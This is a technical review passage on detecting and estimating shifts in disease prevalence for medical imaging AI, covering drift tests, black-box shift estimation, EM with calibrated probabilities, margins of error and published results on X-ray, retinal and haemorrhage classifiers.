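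A detection rate below 5% is no better than chance, since a test at the 5% level raises an alarm that often when nothing has changed. Insensitivity to some changes is a weakness in a general safety monitor, but it can be an advantage when the aim is to track prevalence. A pneumonia network probably scores men and women similarly, so a change in the sex ratio will seldom look like a change in pneumonia prevalence. Feature tests, by contrast, can miss a modest change in prevalence because disease affects only part of what an encoder records about an image, and other differences between patients can hide the change.

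Roschewitz and colleagues therefore combined the two tests and corrected for running both. With 1,000 images, the combined method detected more than 80% of shifts of nearly every kind.

### False alarms

Most detectors raised an alarm on about 5% of test sets drawn without any shift, as intended. The output test and the combined detector did so somewhat more often on mammograms. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute this to imbalanced classes, which can make small random samples differ by chance, but a valid significance test already allows for chance differences.

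A likelier cause is that each exam contributes four images of the same woman, whose breast density is similar in all of them. The team kept each exam's images together when they shuffled the data for the feature test, because separating them would inflate the false-alarm rate. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that treats the four images as independent has the same problem. The problem could also affect hospitals that X-ray the same inpatients every day, and using one image per patient would avoid it.

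At a 5% false-alarm rate, a hospital that tested a separate batch every week would average two or three false alarms a year, with a 93% chance of at least one. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical procedures that limit false alarms when many monitors run at once. A stricter significance level would also reduce false alarms, but the hospital would need more cases to detect the same change.

### Identifying the kind of shift

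An alarm alone does not tell a hospital whether to correct its scores for prevalence or to look for a problem with a scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues added a second stage to distinguish the two:

1. Estimate the new prevalence from the classifier's outputs.
2. Resample the reference set, whose diagnoses are known, to match that estimate.
3. Repeat the feature test. If the resampled reference images no longer differ significantly from the new ones, conclude that only prevalence changed.
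4. If they still differ, conclude that there is a covariate shift and repeat the output test. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, conclude that prevalence changed as well. Otherwise, conclude that only the images changed.

Suppose 24% of a hospital's reference X-rays show pneumonia, and an estimated 10% of the new batch do. The hospital resamples its reference images so that 10% of them show pneumonia. If the new batch still looks different from the resampled images, the lower prevalence cannot fully explain the difference.

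The next table shows how often the procedure reached the right conclusion, averaged over shifts of different sizes.

| Simulated change | Test set | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence only, all collections | 500 images | 85% |
| Prevalence only, all collections | 1,000 images | 95% |
| Scanner or source dataset only | 500 images (250 exams for mammograms) | 89% |
| Prevalence and sex ratio, RSNA | 1,000 images | 97% |
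| Prevalence and sex ratio, PadChest | 1,000 images | 75% |
| Prevalence and source dataset, retinal images | 1,000 images | 100% |
| Prevalence and scanner, PadChest | 1,000 images | 77% |
| Prevalence and scanner, mammograms | 1,000 images | 79% |

The procedure's accuracy on mixed shifts averaged 85% overall but only about 75% on PadChest. Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that 500 new images and at most 2,000 reference images are enough for more than 80% accuracy across all shifts and datasets. Their results do not support this for mixed shifts. Accuracy on two of the four collections, PadChest and the mammograms, averaged below 80% even with 1,000 new images, and the mammogram reference set contained 4,000 images.

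The procedure attributes the shift to prevalence alone when the feature test finds no remaining difference, but a batch may be too small to reveal one. A hospital with few images is therefore more likely to overlook a scanner problem and mistakenly correct the scores for prevalence.

A covariate shift that changes the outputs could also mislead the procedure. Step 1 attributes the change in outputs to prevalence, and step 2 resamples the reference set accordingly. The outputs may then match, and the procedure would report a prevalence change that never happened. The sex and scanner shifts in the table of detection rates seldom changed the outputs, so they tested this risk only mildly.

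### Sample size and the wrong kind of alarm

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, examined how many retinal images different detectors need to detect a shift. They used 130,486 images from 31,805 patients in California and a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4. They applied the same black-box test to the network's outputs, with one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each grade, and compared it with a second network trained to tell old images from new ones and a test based on learned image features.

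The team restricted the new images to one group at a time, such as those from women, those from patients with other health conditions (mainly eye diseases), or those of merely adequate quality, without setting out to change the prevalence of retinopathy. The output test detected the restriction to patients with other conditions every time, even with only 100 test images. It missed the restriction to women and the restriction to Latin American patients, who made up most of the dataset.

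Prevalence probably explains much of this pattern. The published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that roughly 40% of images from patients with other conditions showed referable retinopathy, compared with about 10% of the remaining images. The output test detected this group. It missed women and Latin American patients, for whom the same calculation gives nearly the same prevalence as for the whole dataset.

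The network's sensitivity for referable retinopathy was also higher in patients with other conditions (82%) than in the rest (58%). Higher sensitivity raises the flagged fraction, so an analyst who attributed the whole increase to prevalence would overestimate the difference in prevalence.

The network trained to tell old images from new ones was the best detector overall. It reliably detected the changes in image quality and other conditions with 500 training and 500 test images. It was also the only method to detect the change in sex distribution, but it needed 30,000 training images to do so 79% of the time. Such a network must be trained on images from the new site, whereas the output test works with the classifier already in use. Koch and colleagues caution that a detected shift does not necessarily mean worse performance and recommend that manufacturers investigate the cause before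 acting.

### The arrival of COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detectors on a real change. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A classifier scored each image for 14 findings.

The team compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the periods, and moved both periods forward through the pandemic. When too few patients came in, they extended the periods to reach 500 images. The detector combined the classifier's 14 outputs with a 512-number summary of each image. It used the same kind of distance measure as the feature tests of Roschewitz and colleagues, not a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

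This combined detector flagged a significant change after the first COVID-19 wave began and another after the wave ended, both with a delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have had no warning.

This design inevitably causes some delay because a 30-day period that begins before an outbreak contains many ordinary patients. Extending the periods when X-rays are scarce makes the delay longer. The comparison period also moves, so once it includes COVID-19 patients, the two periods look alike and the alarm stops, even though the patients still differ from those the developers used to validate the classifier. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend a reference set that represents the validation data, which is better for checking whether the old calibration still applies.

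The pandemic result is for the combined detector, so the image summaries may have triggered the alarms, and the experiment does not show that outputs alone can detect a real prevalence shift. The label-shift assumption probably also failed. COVID-19 brought a pattern of lung shadows that had been uncommon before, and fewer patients came to hospital with other diseases. The X-rays counted as showing "pneumonia" or "lung opacity" may therefore have looked different from earlier ones with the same label.

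The p-values were also not corrected for repeated testing, so about one comparison in twenty would fall below 0.05 by chance. Given the timing of the two alarms, chance is unlikely to explain both, but a single alarm in an ordinary year would be less convincing.

Kore and colleagues also simulated changes by adding patients from one group to a random sample. With 4,000 images in each set, the output test was nearly as sensitive as the combined detector. The combined detector detected a change when 5% of the sample was replaced with patients aged 18–35, but it detected additional patients over 65 only when 30% was replaced.

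Kore and colleagues' method needed 4,000 images to detect an increase in the share of men, and only when 40% of the sample was replaced with men. If about half of the original patients were men, that replacement raises their share to 70%. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1. Roschewitz and colleagues detected sex shifts of similar size with far fewer images, and their comparison of encoders suggests why. Kore and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, which may preserve less information about sex. A hospital therefore cannot take a required sample size from one study and apply it to a different detector.

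### Whether detection requires new diagnoses

Researchers disagree on whether any of these tests can replace diagnoses. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct failing medical AI, describes output monitoring as needing no labels and as especially valuable where diagnoses arrive late. Dolin and colleagues write in an appendix that detecting label shift requires true labels from both before and after deployment, though they also acknowledge there that a method by Lipton and colleagues can estimate the shift from unlabelled cases.

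Dolin and colleagues propose comparing the old and new frequencies of disease directly, which requires diagnoses from both periods. But they also assume that P(X | Y) stays fixed, and Lipton and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a change in the classifier's outputs is enough to establish a change in prevalence. New diagnoses are therefore necessary only if the assumption is in doubt. In a hospital it usually is, so it still makes sense to collect some, even though the assumption Dolin and colleagues make would render them unnecessary.

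Lipton and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits by removing some of the fives from a classifier's training and validation data. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's outputs detected the change almost as reliably as a test on the true labels. Medical classifiers make many more mistakes, so their outputs are a weaker substitute for the true labels.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in prevalence from 5% to 10%, a hospital that knew its old prevalence precisely would need confirmed diagnoses for about 185 randomly chosen patients. If it knew only what fraction of patients a classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity had flagged, it would need about 1,600 patients. Where a classifier already scores hundreds of images a day, 1,600 unlabelled cases are much easier to obtain than 185 confirmed diagnoses.

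Without diagnoses, a significant test on classifier outputs shows that the new cases differ from the reference cases in some way that affects the scores. Lipton and colleagues point out that their test can also detect covariate shift and other changes, so it is useful as a general alarm but does not identify prevalence as the cause. In the sepsis models, for example, alert rates rose for reasons other than prevalence.

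A negative result is also ambiguous, because the batch may be too small or two changes may cancel out. In the example above, the rise in prevalence would increase the flagged fraction from 23% to 26%. If specificity improved from 80% to 83% at the same time, the flagged fraction would stay at 23%.

Classifier outputs can sometimes show that the label-shift assumption is false. If only prevalence has changed, the new scores must be a mixture of the old scores of diseased and healthy patients. If no mixture fits, something else has changed. Lipton and colleagues suggest a similar check on image features, in which the analyst reweights the reference cases to the estimated prevalence and measures how much they still differ from the new cases. The second stage of the method by Roschewitz and colleagues uses the same principle.

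Passing such a check does not prove the assumption. If a clinic began to receive healthy patients with old lung scars that neither the classifier nor the encoder could distinguish from pneumonia, the new images would be consistent with a higher prevalence, and only diagnoses could show that pneumonia had not become more common.

Kore and colleagues suggest using drift detection to decide when to collect new labels. A hospital could run an output test on every batch and confirm the diagnoses of a few hundred patients after an alarm. The hospital would have to choose these patients at random from everyone examined, including those the classifier had not flagged, because checking only flagged patients would reveal the PPV but not the prevalence.

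## Estimating the new prevalence from classifier outputs

A detection test can show that prevalence has probably changed, but applying the odds rule requires a value for the new prevalence. If the label-shift assumption holds, the hospital can estimate it from the classifier's outputs on undiagnosed patients. The simplest method uses only the count of flagged cases, and more precise methods use calibrated probabilities.

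### From flagged fraction to prevalence

The flagged fraction f is made up of true and false alarms:

f = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

A hospital can count f on new patients. Sensitivity and specificity come from a reference set of diagnosed cases that the developers did not use for training. Solving for prevalence gives

π = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Suppose a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 260 of 1,000 new patients. If all 1,000 were healthy, it would flag about 200. Each patient who is diseased rather than healthy raises the expected number of flags by 0.6 (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The 60 extra flags therefore imply about 100 diseased patients, a prevalence of 10%. Using the flagged fraction, 26%, as the estimate would give a prevalence more than twice as high.

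The epidemiologists Buck and Gart published a forerunner of the method in 1966. Lipton and colleagues learned of it after submitting their own version.

The formula can return a negative prevalence. If the same classifier flagged 190 of 1,000 patients, the estimate would be −1.7%. When a disease is rare, chance alone often produces negative estimates, and the usual remedy is to report zero. But a hospital that averages weekly estimates should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zeros makes the average too high. If the flagged fraction is further below the 20% false-positive rate than chance can explain, specificity has probably changed and the formula no longer applies.

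### More than two classes

A classifier that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4 has five unknown class frequencies, so the estimate needs five equations. For each predicted grade i,

share of new cases predicted as i = Σⱼ P(predicted i | true grade j) × Q(true grade j).

The hospital uses the reference set to calculate the confusion matrix, whose entries are the probabilities P(predicted i | true grade j). Lipton and colleagues invert this matrix to solve for the new frequencies, a method they call black-box shift estimation. The matrix has an inverse only if no class produces the same distribution of predictions as a mixture of the others. With two classes, this again means that Se + Sp − 1 is not zero.

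Rare classes can break the method. If a network never predicts grade 4, one row of the matrix contains only zeros and the matrix has no inverse. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging classes, which gives up the separate frequencies of the merged grades but still allows estimates for the rest. They also suggest using average probabilities in place of predicted classes. With two classes, that version is

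π = (mean score of new cases − mean score of healthy reference cases) / (mean score of diseased reference cases − mean score of healthy reference cases).

The scores don't have to be calibrated, because any distortion affects the new cases and the reference cases alike.

Lipton and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error of the estimated ratios of new to old class frequencies. The bound on the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of cases in the smaller of the two sets, labelled or new. It rises steeply as the classifier gets worse at separating the classes, or as any class becomes rare in the labelled set. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend equal numbers of each class in the labelled set when nothing is known about the new frequencies. The bound is too loose for planning a study. For a two-class classifier with 65% sensitivity and specificity and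 a balanced labelled set, it applies only above about 37,000 labelled cases.

### Expectation-maximisation

The flagged fraction treats a score just above the threshold the same as a score of 0.99. Saerens and colleagues use the scores themselves, in a loop based on a general statistical method called expectation-maximisation (EM):

1. Guess the new prevalence. The usual first guess is the old prevalence.
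2. Correct every new patient's probability to the guessed prevalence with the odds rule.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. The average is the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

The table follows five patients scored by a classifier calibrated at 50% prevalence.

| Old score | Round 1 (guess 0.50) | Round 2 (guess 0.38) | Round 3 (guess 0.31) | Final (0.22) |
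|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| **Average** | **0.38** | **0.31** | **0.27** | **0.22** |

In round 1 the guess equals the old prevalence, so the scores don't change, and they average 0.38. In round 2 the odds rule multiplies each patient's odds by 0.38/0.62, or 0.61. The first patient's odds fall from 9 to 5.5, which is a probability of 0.85. The average score falls to 0.31.

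The first average is too high because the old scores are based on a prevalence of 50%. For example, the second patient's image is equally common in diseased and healthy people, so it isn't evidence for or against disease, but the patient still counts as half a case in round 1. Each round further reduces the old prevalence's effect on the scores.

The loop ends at the maximum likelihood estimate, the prevalence that makes the observed scores most probable. Saerens and colleagues warned that it might stop at a local maximum, but Alexandari and colleagues later proved that the log-likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum.

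Saerens and colleagues add a test of whether the estimate differs significantly from the old prevalence. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the two, and with two classes, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For the five patients the statistic is 0.7, so their scores don't show a significant change in prevalence.

### Why EM needs calibrated probabilities

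EM uses each score as a measure of how much more common the image is among diseased patients than among healthy ones. If the scores are too extreme, EM estimates the prevalence as if the classifier separated the two groups better than it does.

Suppose the classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity gives only two scores. If it is calibrated at 50% prevalence, it gives 0.80 to flagged patients and 0.20 to the rest. At a true prevalence of 10%, it flags 26% of patients, and both EM and the flagged-fraction formula return 10%. If the classifier is instead overconfident and gives the same patients scores of 0.90 and 0.10, EM returns (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80, or 20%, because those scores imply a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The flagged-fraction formula still returns 10%, because it uses the measured sensitivity and specificity rather than the scores.

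*A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) distinguishes the original loop from a later variant, maximum likelihood label shift, which calibrates the scores first. Alexandari and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday photographs in ten classes, by simulating large shifts with 8,000 labelled and 8,000 new images. The figures are median squared errors in the estimated ratios of new to old class frequencies.

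| Calibration | EM | Confusion matrix, average probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0080 | 0.0009 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0069 | 0.0009 |
| Temperature scaling with bias terms | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |

Without calibration, EM's error was almost nine times that of the confusion-matrix method, but calibration with bias terms reduced it to about a fifth of that method's error. Temperature scaling alone barely helped.

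For the "old prevalence" in step 2, Alexandari and colleagues recommend using the average calibrated probability on the reference set instead of the share of diseased cases in it. If the two values differ and the loop starts from the diseased share, it will drift away from the old prevalence even when nothing has changed. With bias-corrected calibration, the two values should be nearly equal.

Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion-matrix method on the artificial data described earlier. The estimates are averages over ten repetitions.

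| True share of first class | EM | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Both methods pulled the estimate towards 50%, the share in the training data, and the confusion matrix method did so more strongly. But the comparison disadvantaged the confusion matrix method, because the team calculated the matrix on the training cases, where networks usually perform better than on new ones. A network that is right 90% of the time in both classes assigns 18% of cases to the first class when that class's true share is 10%. The estimate of 18.1% is almost the same as this raw fraction, so the network probably classified its training cases almost perfectly, which left the formula with almost nothing to correct. Calculating the matrix on a separate reference set would have avoided this error.

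An imperfect estimate can still improve decisions. When the true share was 10%, correcting the scores with the EM estimate gave 93.6% accuracy, close to the 94.0% reached with the true share. When the share had not changed, the correction lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore advise correcting the scores only when a statistical test finds a significant change in the share.

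### Class-probability matching and newer estimators

Class-probability matching (Wen, Betken and Hang, 2024, *Class Probability Matching with Calibrated Networks for Label Shift Adaptation*) also estimates the ratio of new to old frequency for each class. Given a trial set of ratios, it weights each new case by 1 / Σₖ (ratio for class k × old probability of class k). If the ratios are correct, this weighting undoes the shift, making the new cases resemble the old population. The method then averages the weighted old probabilities and compares them with the old class frequencies, and a standard optimiser adjusts the ratios until the two agree as closely as possible. For the five patients above, the ratios are 0.44 for disease and 1.56 for health, and the weighted average probability of disease is 0.50, the old prevalence.

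These ratios give a prevalence of 22%, the same as EM's estimate. The results agree because dividing EM's stopping condition by the class ratio gives the matching equation. With the same calibrated scores and old prevalence, the two methods should agree for any two-class classifier, as long as the estimate lies between 0 and 100%. But Wen and colleagues report smaller errors with matching than with EM on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, using the same calibration for both. Only ten of the classes appeared in their new data. The difference may come from how the two algorithms handle the 90 absent classes, when they stop, and how they set the old frequencies. These details probably matter little for a classifier that only separates diseased from healthy.

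Wen and colleagues tested the method only on handwritten digits and everyday photographs. Roschewitz and colleagues use it on medical images, as the first step in identifying the kind of shift. Their paper defines the ratio as old over new but then uses it as new over old, which is the correct form to implement.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents a method meant to rely less on calibration. The method counts the predicted classes among the classifier's most confident cases and uses these counts as a first estimate of prevalence. It then takes the remaining cases in order of falling confidence, corrects each case's predicted probabilities with the current estimate, and adds the most likely class to the count. Because it records only the most likely class, the exact probabilities matter less than in EM. But the method assumes an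 accurate classifier whose errors lie mostly among its least confident cases, and a chest X-ray classifier with an AUROC of 0.70 makes errors at all levels of confidence. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on handwritten digits and everyday photographs.

*Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) presents a method designed to give valid statistical inference with the smallest sampling error achievable in large samples. The method also covers non-categorical outcomes, such as continuous measurements. It requires the individual labelled cases as well as the new ones, so a hospital that has only the vendor's published sensitivity and specificity could not use it.

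### How precise the estimate is

With m new cases, the 95% margin of the flagged-fraction estimate is approximately

±1.96 × √[f(1 − f) / m] / (Se + Sp − 1).

The margin of error for the estimated prevalence is the ordinary margin for a proportion divided by Se + Sp − 1. The division makes the margin wider, and much wider if the classifier is weak.

The COVID-19 study at M Health Fairview provides realistic numbers. Each of its four periods in early 2021 contained about 1,334 X-rays, and overall prevalence was 4.8%. The table compares a classifier with performance typical of the study's AUROC, 0.70, to a much better one.

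| | Se 65%, Sp 65% | Se 90%, Sp 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected flagged fraction | 36.4% | 9.1% |
| Margin for flagged fraction | ±2.6 points | ±1.5 points |
| Se + Sp − 1 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Margin for prevalence | ±8.6 points | ±1.8 points |

The weaker classifier gives a prevalence range of zero to 13%, which is too wide to detect the real fall over those weeks, from 7.1% to 3.5%. The better classifier gives a range of about 3% to 7% and would probably detect the fall.

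Using 1,334 outputs from the weaker classifier gives about the same precision as confirming the diagnoses of roughly two dozen randomly chosen patients. Using the same number of outputs from the better classifier is equivalent to confirming about 530 diagnoses.

EM can do somewhat better because it uses the whole range of scores. If the log-odds of the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the scores are perfectly calibrated, the margin at an AUROC of 0.70 shrinks from almost 9 percentage points to about 7, which is still too wide to be useful at a prevalence of 4.8%.

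All these margins leave out uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. With n₁ diseased and n₀ healthy reference cases, the fuller formula is

±1.96 × √[f(1 − f)/m + π²·Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀] / (Se + Sp − 1).

If the reference set contains 500 diseased and 500 healthy patients, the margins grow to ±16 points for the weaker classifier and ±2.8 for the better one. Scoring more new patients cannot remove this extra uncertainty. Even with unlimited new X-rays, the weaker classifier's margin would be ±13 points.

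Nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from estimating specificity, because about 95% of the patients are healthy. A hospital that knows a disease is rare should therefore collect more healthy reference cases than diseased ones. The equal split that Lipton and colleagues recommend is for a hospital with no idea of the new prevalence.

### Rare diseases, weak classifiers and small sites

The next table gives the margin in percentage points when sensitivity and specificity are known exactly.

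| Sensitivity, specificity | True prevalence | 200 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65%, 65% | 5% | ±22 | ±10 | ±3.1 |
| 90%, 95% | 5% | ±4.7 | ±2.1 | ±0.7 |
| 65%, 99.8% | 5% | ±3.9 | ±1.7 | ±0.6 |
| 65%, 65% | 1% | ±22 | ±10 | ±3.1 |
| 90%, 95% | 1% | ±3.8 | ±1.7 | ±0.5 |
| 65%, 99.8% | 1% | ±2.0 | ±0.9 | ±0.3 |

The values for 200 cases at 1% prevalence are rough, since the formula works poorly when only a handful of flags are expected.

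At 1% prevalence, the estimate from a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity is uncertain by half of the true value, even with 10,000 cases. A small error in the assumed specificity has a larger effect. If the hospital believes specificity is 95% but it is really 94%, the estimate rises by about 1.2 percentage points, which more than doubles it. Scoring more patients does not reduce this error.

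The classifier with 65% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity misses about a third of diseased patients, but it gives the narrowest margins in the table because its few false positives add little uncertainty to the count of true ones. A screening programme with access to the scores can therefore use a high cut-off to estimate prevalence and a lower one to decide whom to recall. It would need a large healthy reference set to measure such a high specificity.

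A small clinic can estimate prevalence more precisely by pooling several weeks of cases. Lipton and colleagues note that a longer window reduces sampling error but makes the estimate less current. A clinic that pools three months of X-rays during an epidemic may get a precise average of the prevalence at the peak and in the weeks before it, but that average would be wrong for both periods.

With 100 cases, a true prevalence of 20% and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity, a single prevalence estimate based on the fraction of cases flagged has a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points. Saerens and colleagues reduced the new dataset from 1,000 cases to 100 and concluded that its size mattered little. However, their table reports averages over ten repetitions, in which individual errors largely cancel, while a clinic makes one estimate at a time.

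### What the vendor and the hospital have to supply

| Estimator | From each new case | From labelled reference cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged fraction | Flag | Sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use |
| Confusion matrix, several classes | Predicted class | How often the classifier assigns each true class to each predicted class |
| Average score | Score | Mean scores of diseased and healthy cases |
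| EM | Calibrated probability | Cases for calibration, and their average calibrated probability |
| Class-probability matching | Calibrated probability | Cases for calibration, and the old class frequencies |

A hospital whose software shows only flags is limited to the first estimator, or the second if the software reports several classes. If the vendor releases scores but no labelled cases, the hospital needs to assemble its own labelled reference set before it can calibrate the scores. EM also needs every patient's score, including scores below the threshold, which some programs may not store.

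By the margin formula, estimating a prevalence of 4.8% to within 2 percentage points requires about 1,100 new cases with the classifier that has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and about 25,000 with the one that has 65% for both. Both figures assume that the hospital knows each classifier's sensitivity and specificity exactly.

Published sensitivity and specificity may not be accurate enough for this estimate. The haemorrhage detector RAPID ICH had a specificity of 95.3% in one study but 74% in a later one. A hospital that combined the later study's flagged fraction and sensitivity with the earlier specificity would have estimated a prevalence of about 31%, when the prevalence in the later study was about 7.5%. The reference cases should therefore come from the hospital's own patients and scanners where possible, and the hospital should renew them when the vendor updates the software.

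## Tests of estimation and correction on medical data

Prevalence estimates from classifier outputs work fairly well on medical images when researchers create the prevalence change by resampling, but much worse when the patients come from different hospitals or countries. A study of dengue in five countries found that correcting a classifier's probabilities with the true prevalence usually helps, but that estimates from the outputs were too erratic to use in its place. There are no known tests in a live clinical system.

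### Simulated shifts in retinal photographs and chest X-rays

Alexandari and colleagues tested EM on both everyday and retinal photographs. The retinal photographs came from a public competition and were graded for retinopathy from 0 (healthy) to 4, with 73% graded healthy. In each of 100 trials, the team used 500 to 1,500 of 3,514 images to calibrate an existing network. They built a test set from the remaining images, making either 50% or 90% of it healthy and keeping the proportions among the four disease grades the same.

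The table shows how many percentage points EM's correction added to accuracy with 1,500 calibration images.

| Calibration before EM | 50% healthy | 90% healthy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Temperature scaling with bias terms | 4.6 | 3.7 |

The team measured the estimates by the squared error in each grade's ratio of new to old frequency, averaged over the five grades. With bias terms, the results imply a typical error of about 0.44 in the 50% test, where each disease grade was 1.85 times as frequent as before, and about 0.10 in the 90% test, where each was 0.37 times as frequent. Both errors are roughly a quarter of the ratio for a disease grade. The rarest grades probably contributed most of the error, so the estimated share of diseased eyes may have been more accurate.

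The method can also fail badly, as the retinal test shows. Alexandari and colleagues calibrated the network by temperature scaling without bias terms, then gave EM the true old frequencies of the grades instead of the average calibrated probabilities they recommend. Accuracy fell by 65 points in the 50% test and by 92 points in the 90% test. A 92-point fall leaves accuracy at 8% at most, whereas calling every eye healthy would have been right for 90% of the images in that test. With bias terms, the choice between the two made no difference. A hospital can check for this failure by first running the whole procedure on reference cases with an unchanged prevalence. If EM estimates a change there, the calibration or the old frequencies are at fault.

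Some of the 3.7-point gain in accuracy may have come with more missed disease, as in the earlier example of a raised cut-off. Alexandari and colleagues measured calibration only on images without a shift, so their results don't show how well the corrected probabilities matched the new frequencies of disease. On the images without a shift, bias terms reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.7 to 2.1 percentage points.

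Later work mostly supports the method under simulated shifts. Alexandari and colleagues cite an independent comparison by Garg and colleagues (2020) that also favoured EM with bias-corrected calibration over confusion-matrix methods. In a simulation in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), deliberately distorting the probabilities made a label-free estimate of the new class frequencies worse, especially when the probabilities were underconfident. The estimate was still far closer to the new frequencies than the old frequencies were. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* is more cautious about correcting with its estimates than about the estimates themselves, and concludes that the correction "could contribute" to better decisions. If that study simulated its shifts, as the original 30-task study did, the label-shift assumption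 held in every test.

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, tested a variant of EM on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They varied how strongly pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, was linked to the patient's sex. Their network predicts effusion and sex together, and EM estimates how often each of the four combinations occurs at the new hospital. The method requires patients' sex in the development data but not in the new hospital's data.

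This correction multiplies the odds by different numbers for men and women, so unlike the ordinary correction, it can change the AUROC. If 30% of each sex had an effusion in the development data, but 40% of men and 20% of women have one at a new hospital, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.61 for a man and 0.37 for a woman.

The uncorrected network's AUROC fell steadily as the link between sex and effusion moved further from the one in the development data. Networks trained to ignore sex kept a constant AUROC, and the corrected network outperformed them when the link was strong in either direction. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a patient's sex is forbidden in some uses. They also assume that X-rays look the same at both hospitals for any given combination of sex and disease, which held in this test because they simulated the shift.

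### Scans from different hospitals

*Test-time Adaptation with Calibration of Medical Image Classification Nets* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used data from real hospitals with different mixes of disease stages. One network graded liver fibrosis (scarring) from 0 to 4 on CT scans, and another graded the severity of COVID-19 on a six-level scale. The team believed theirs was the first method to address label shift in medical image classification, although Alexandari and colleagues had already published their retinal tests.

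The method adapts to a new hospital without estimating prevalence. During training, it builds one classifier for each stage, adjusted to a population in which that stage dominates. At the new hospital, it makes two altered copies of each scan, for example by rotating the image or adding noise. It then looks for the weighted average of the classifiers whose predictions for the two copies are most similar. The idea is that a classifier suited to the local mix of stages will give stable predictions.

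| Test hospital | Patients | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver, hospital A | 99 | 52.5% | 61.0% | 0.777 | 0.823 |
| Liver, hospital B | 50 | 40.7% | 50.7% | 0.688 | 0.724 |
| COVID-19 | 370 | 36.2% | 40.2% | 0.684 | 0.711 |

The gains amount to about eight patients at hospital A, five at hospital B and 15 in the COVID-19 test. Ma and colleagues report the variation across three training runs, but this doesn't include the larger uncertainty from having so few patients.

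It is also doubtful that the stage mix alone caused the original drop in performance. Ma and colleagues used the Obuchowski index, a measure for ordered stages that they describe as unbiased when the mix changes. If only the mix had changed, the index should have stayed about the same, but it was 12.9% lower at hospital A and 27.5% lower at hospital B than at the hospital that supplied the training scans. They point out that a program for outlining the liver worked equally well at all three hospitals, but scarring can look different even on scans where the liver is easy to outline. Their better evidence is that the network improved when they resampled its training data towards hospital A's mix.

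They compared their method with five others, none of which estimates prevalence by EM or from a confusion matrix. The results therefore don't show whether the simpler correction would have done as well.

Published results for Aidoc, the brain haemorrhage detector discussed earlier, allow a rough test of the flagged-fraction formula. The next table compares the prevalence and PPV from studies at five other hospitals with what each hospital would have calculated if it had known only its own flagged fraction and the software's sensitivity and specificity in Geneva (84.0% and 94.4%). The figures are calculated from rounded published results, and nobody ran this as an experiment.

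| Study | Flagged fraction | Estimated prevalence | Actual prevalence | Predicted PPV | Measured PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zia | 8.0% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 32% | 65% |
| Kau | 9.5% | 4.9% | 9.7% | 44% | 70% |
| Voter | 11.1% | 7.0% | 9.8% | 53% | 81% |
| Seyam | 17.7% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 73% | 71% |
| Davis | 18.2% | 16.0% | 18.2% | 74% | 73% |

The formula correctly separates the three hospitals with lower prevalence from the two with higher prevalence, but its estimate is half the true prevalence at two of them. Specificity at the three lower-prevalence hospitals was about 97–98%, so the software raised fewer false alarms there than in Geneva. Because the formula uses Geneva's specificity, fewer false alarms lead to a lower prevalence estimate. Chance error in that specificity, which was measured on 1,822 patients without haemorrhage, could shift the estimates by only about 1.3 percentage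 points.

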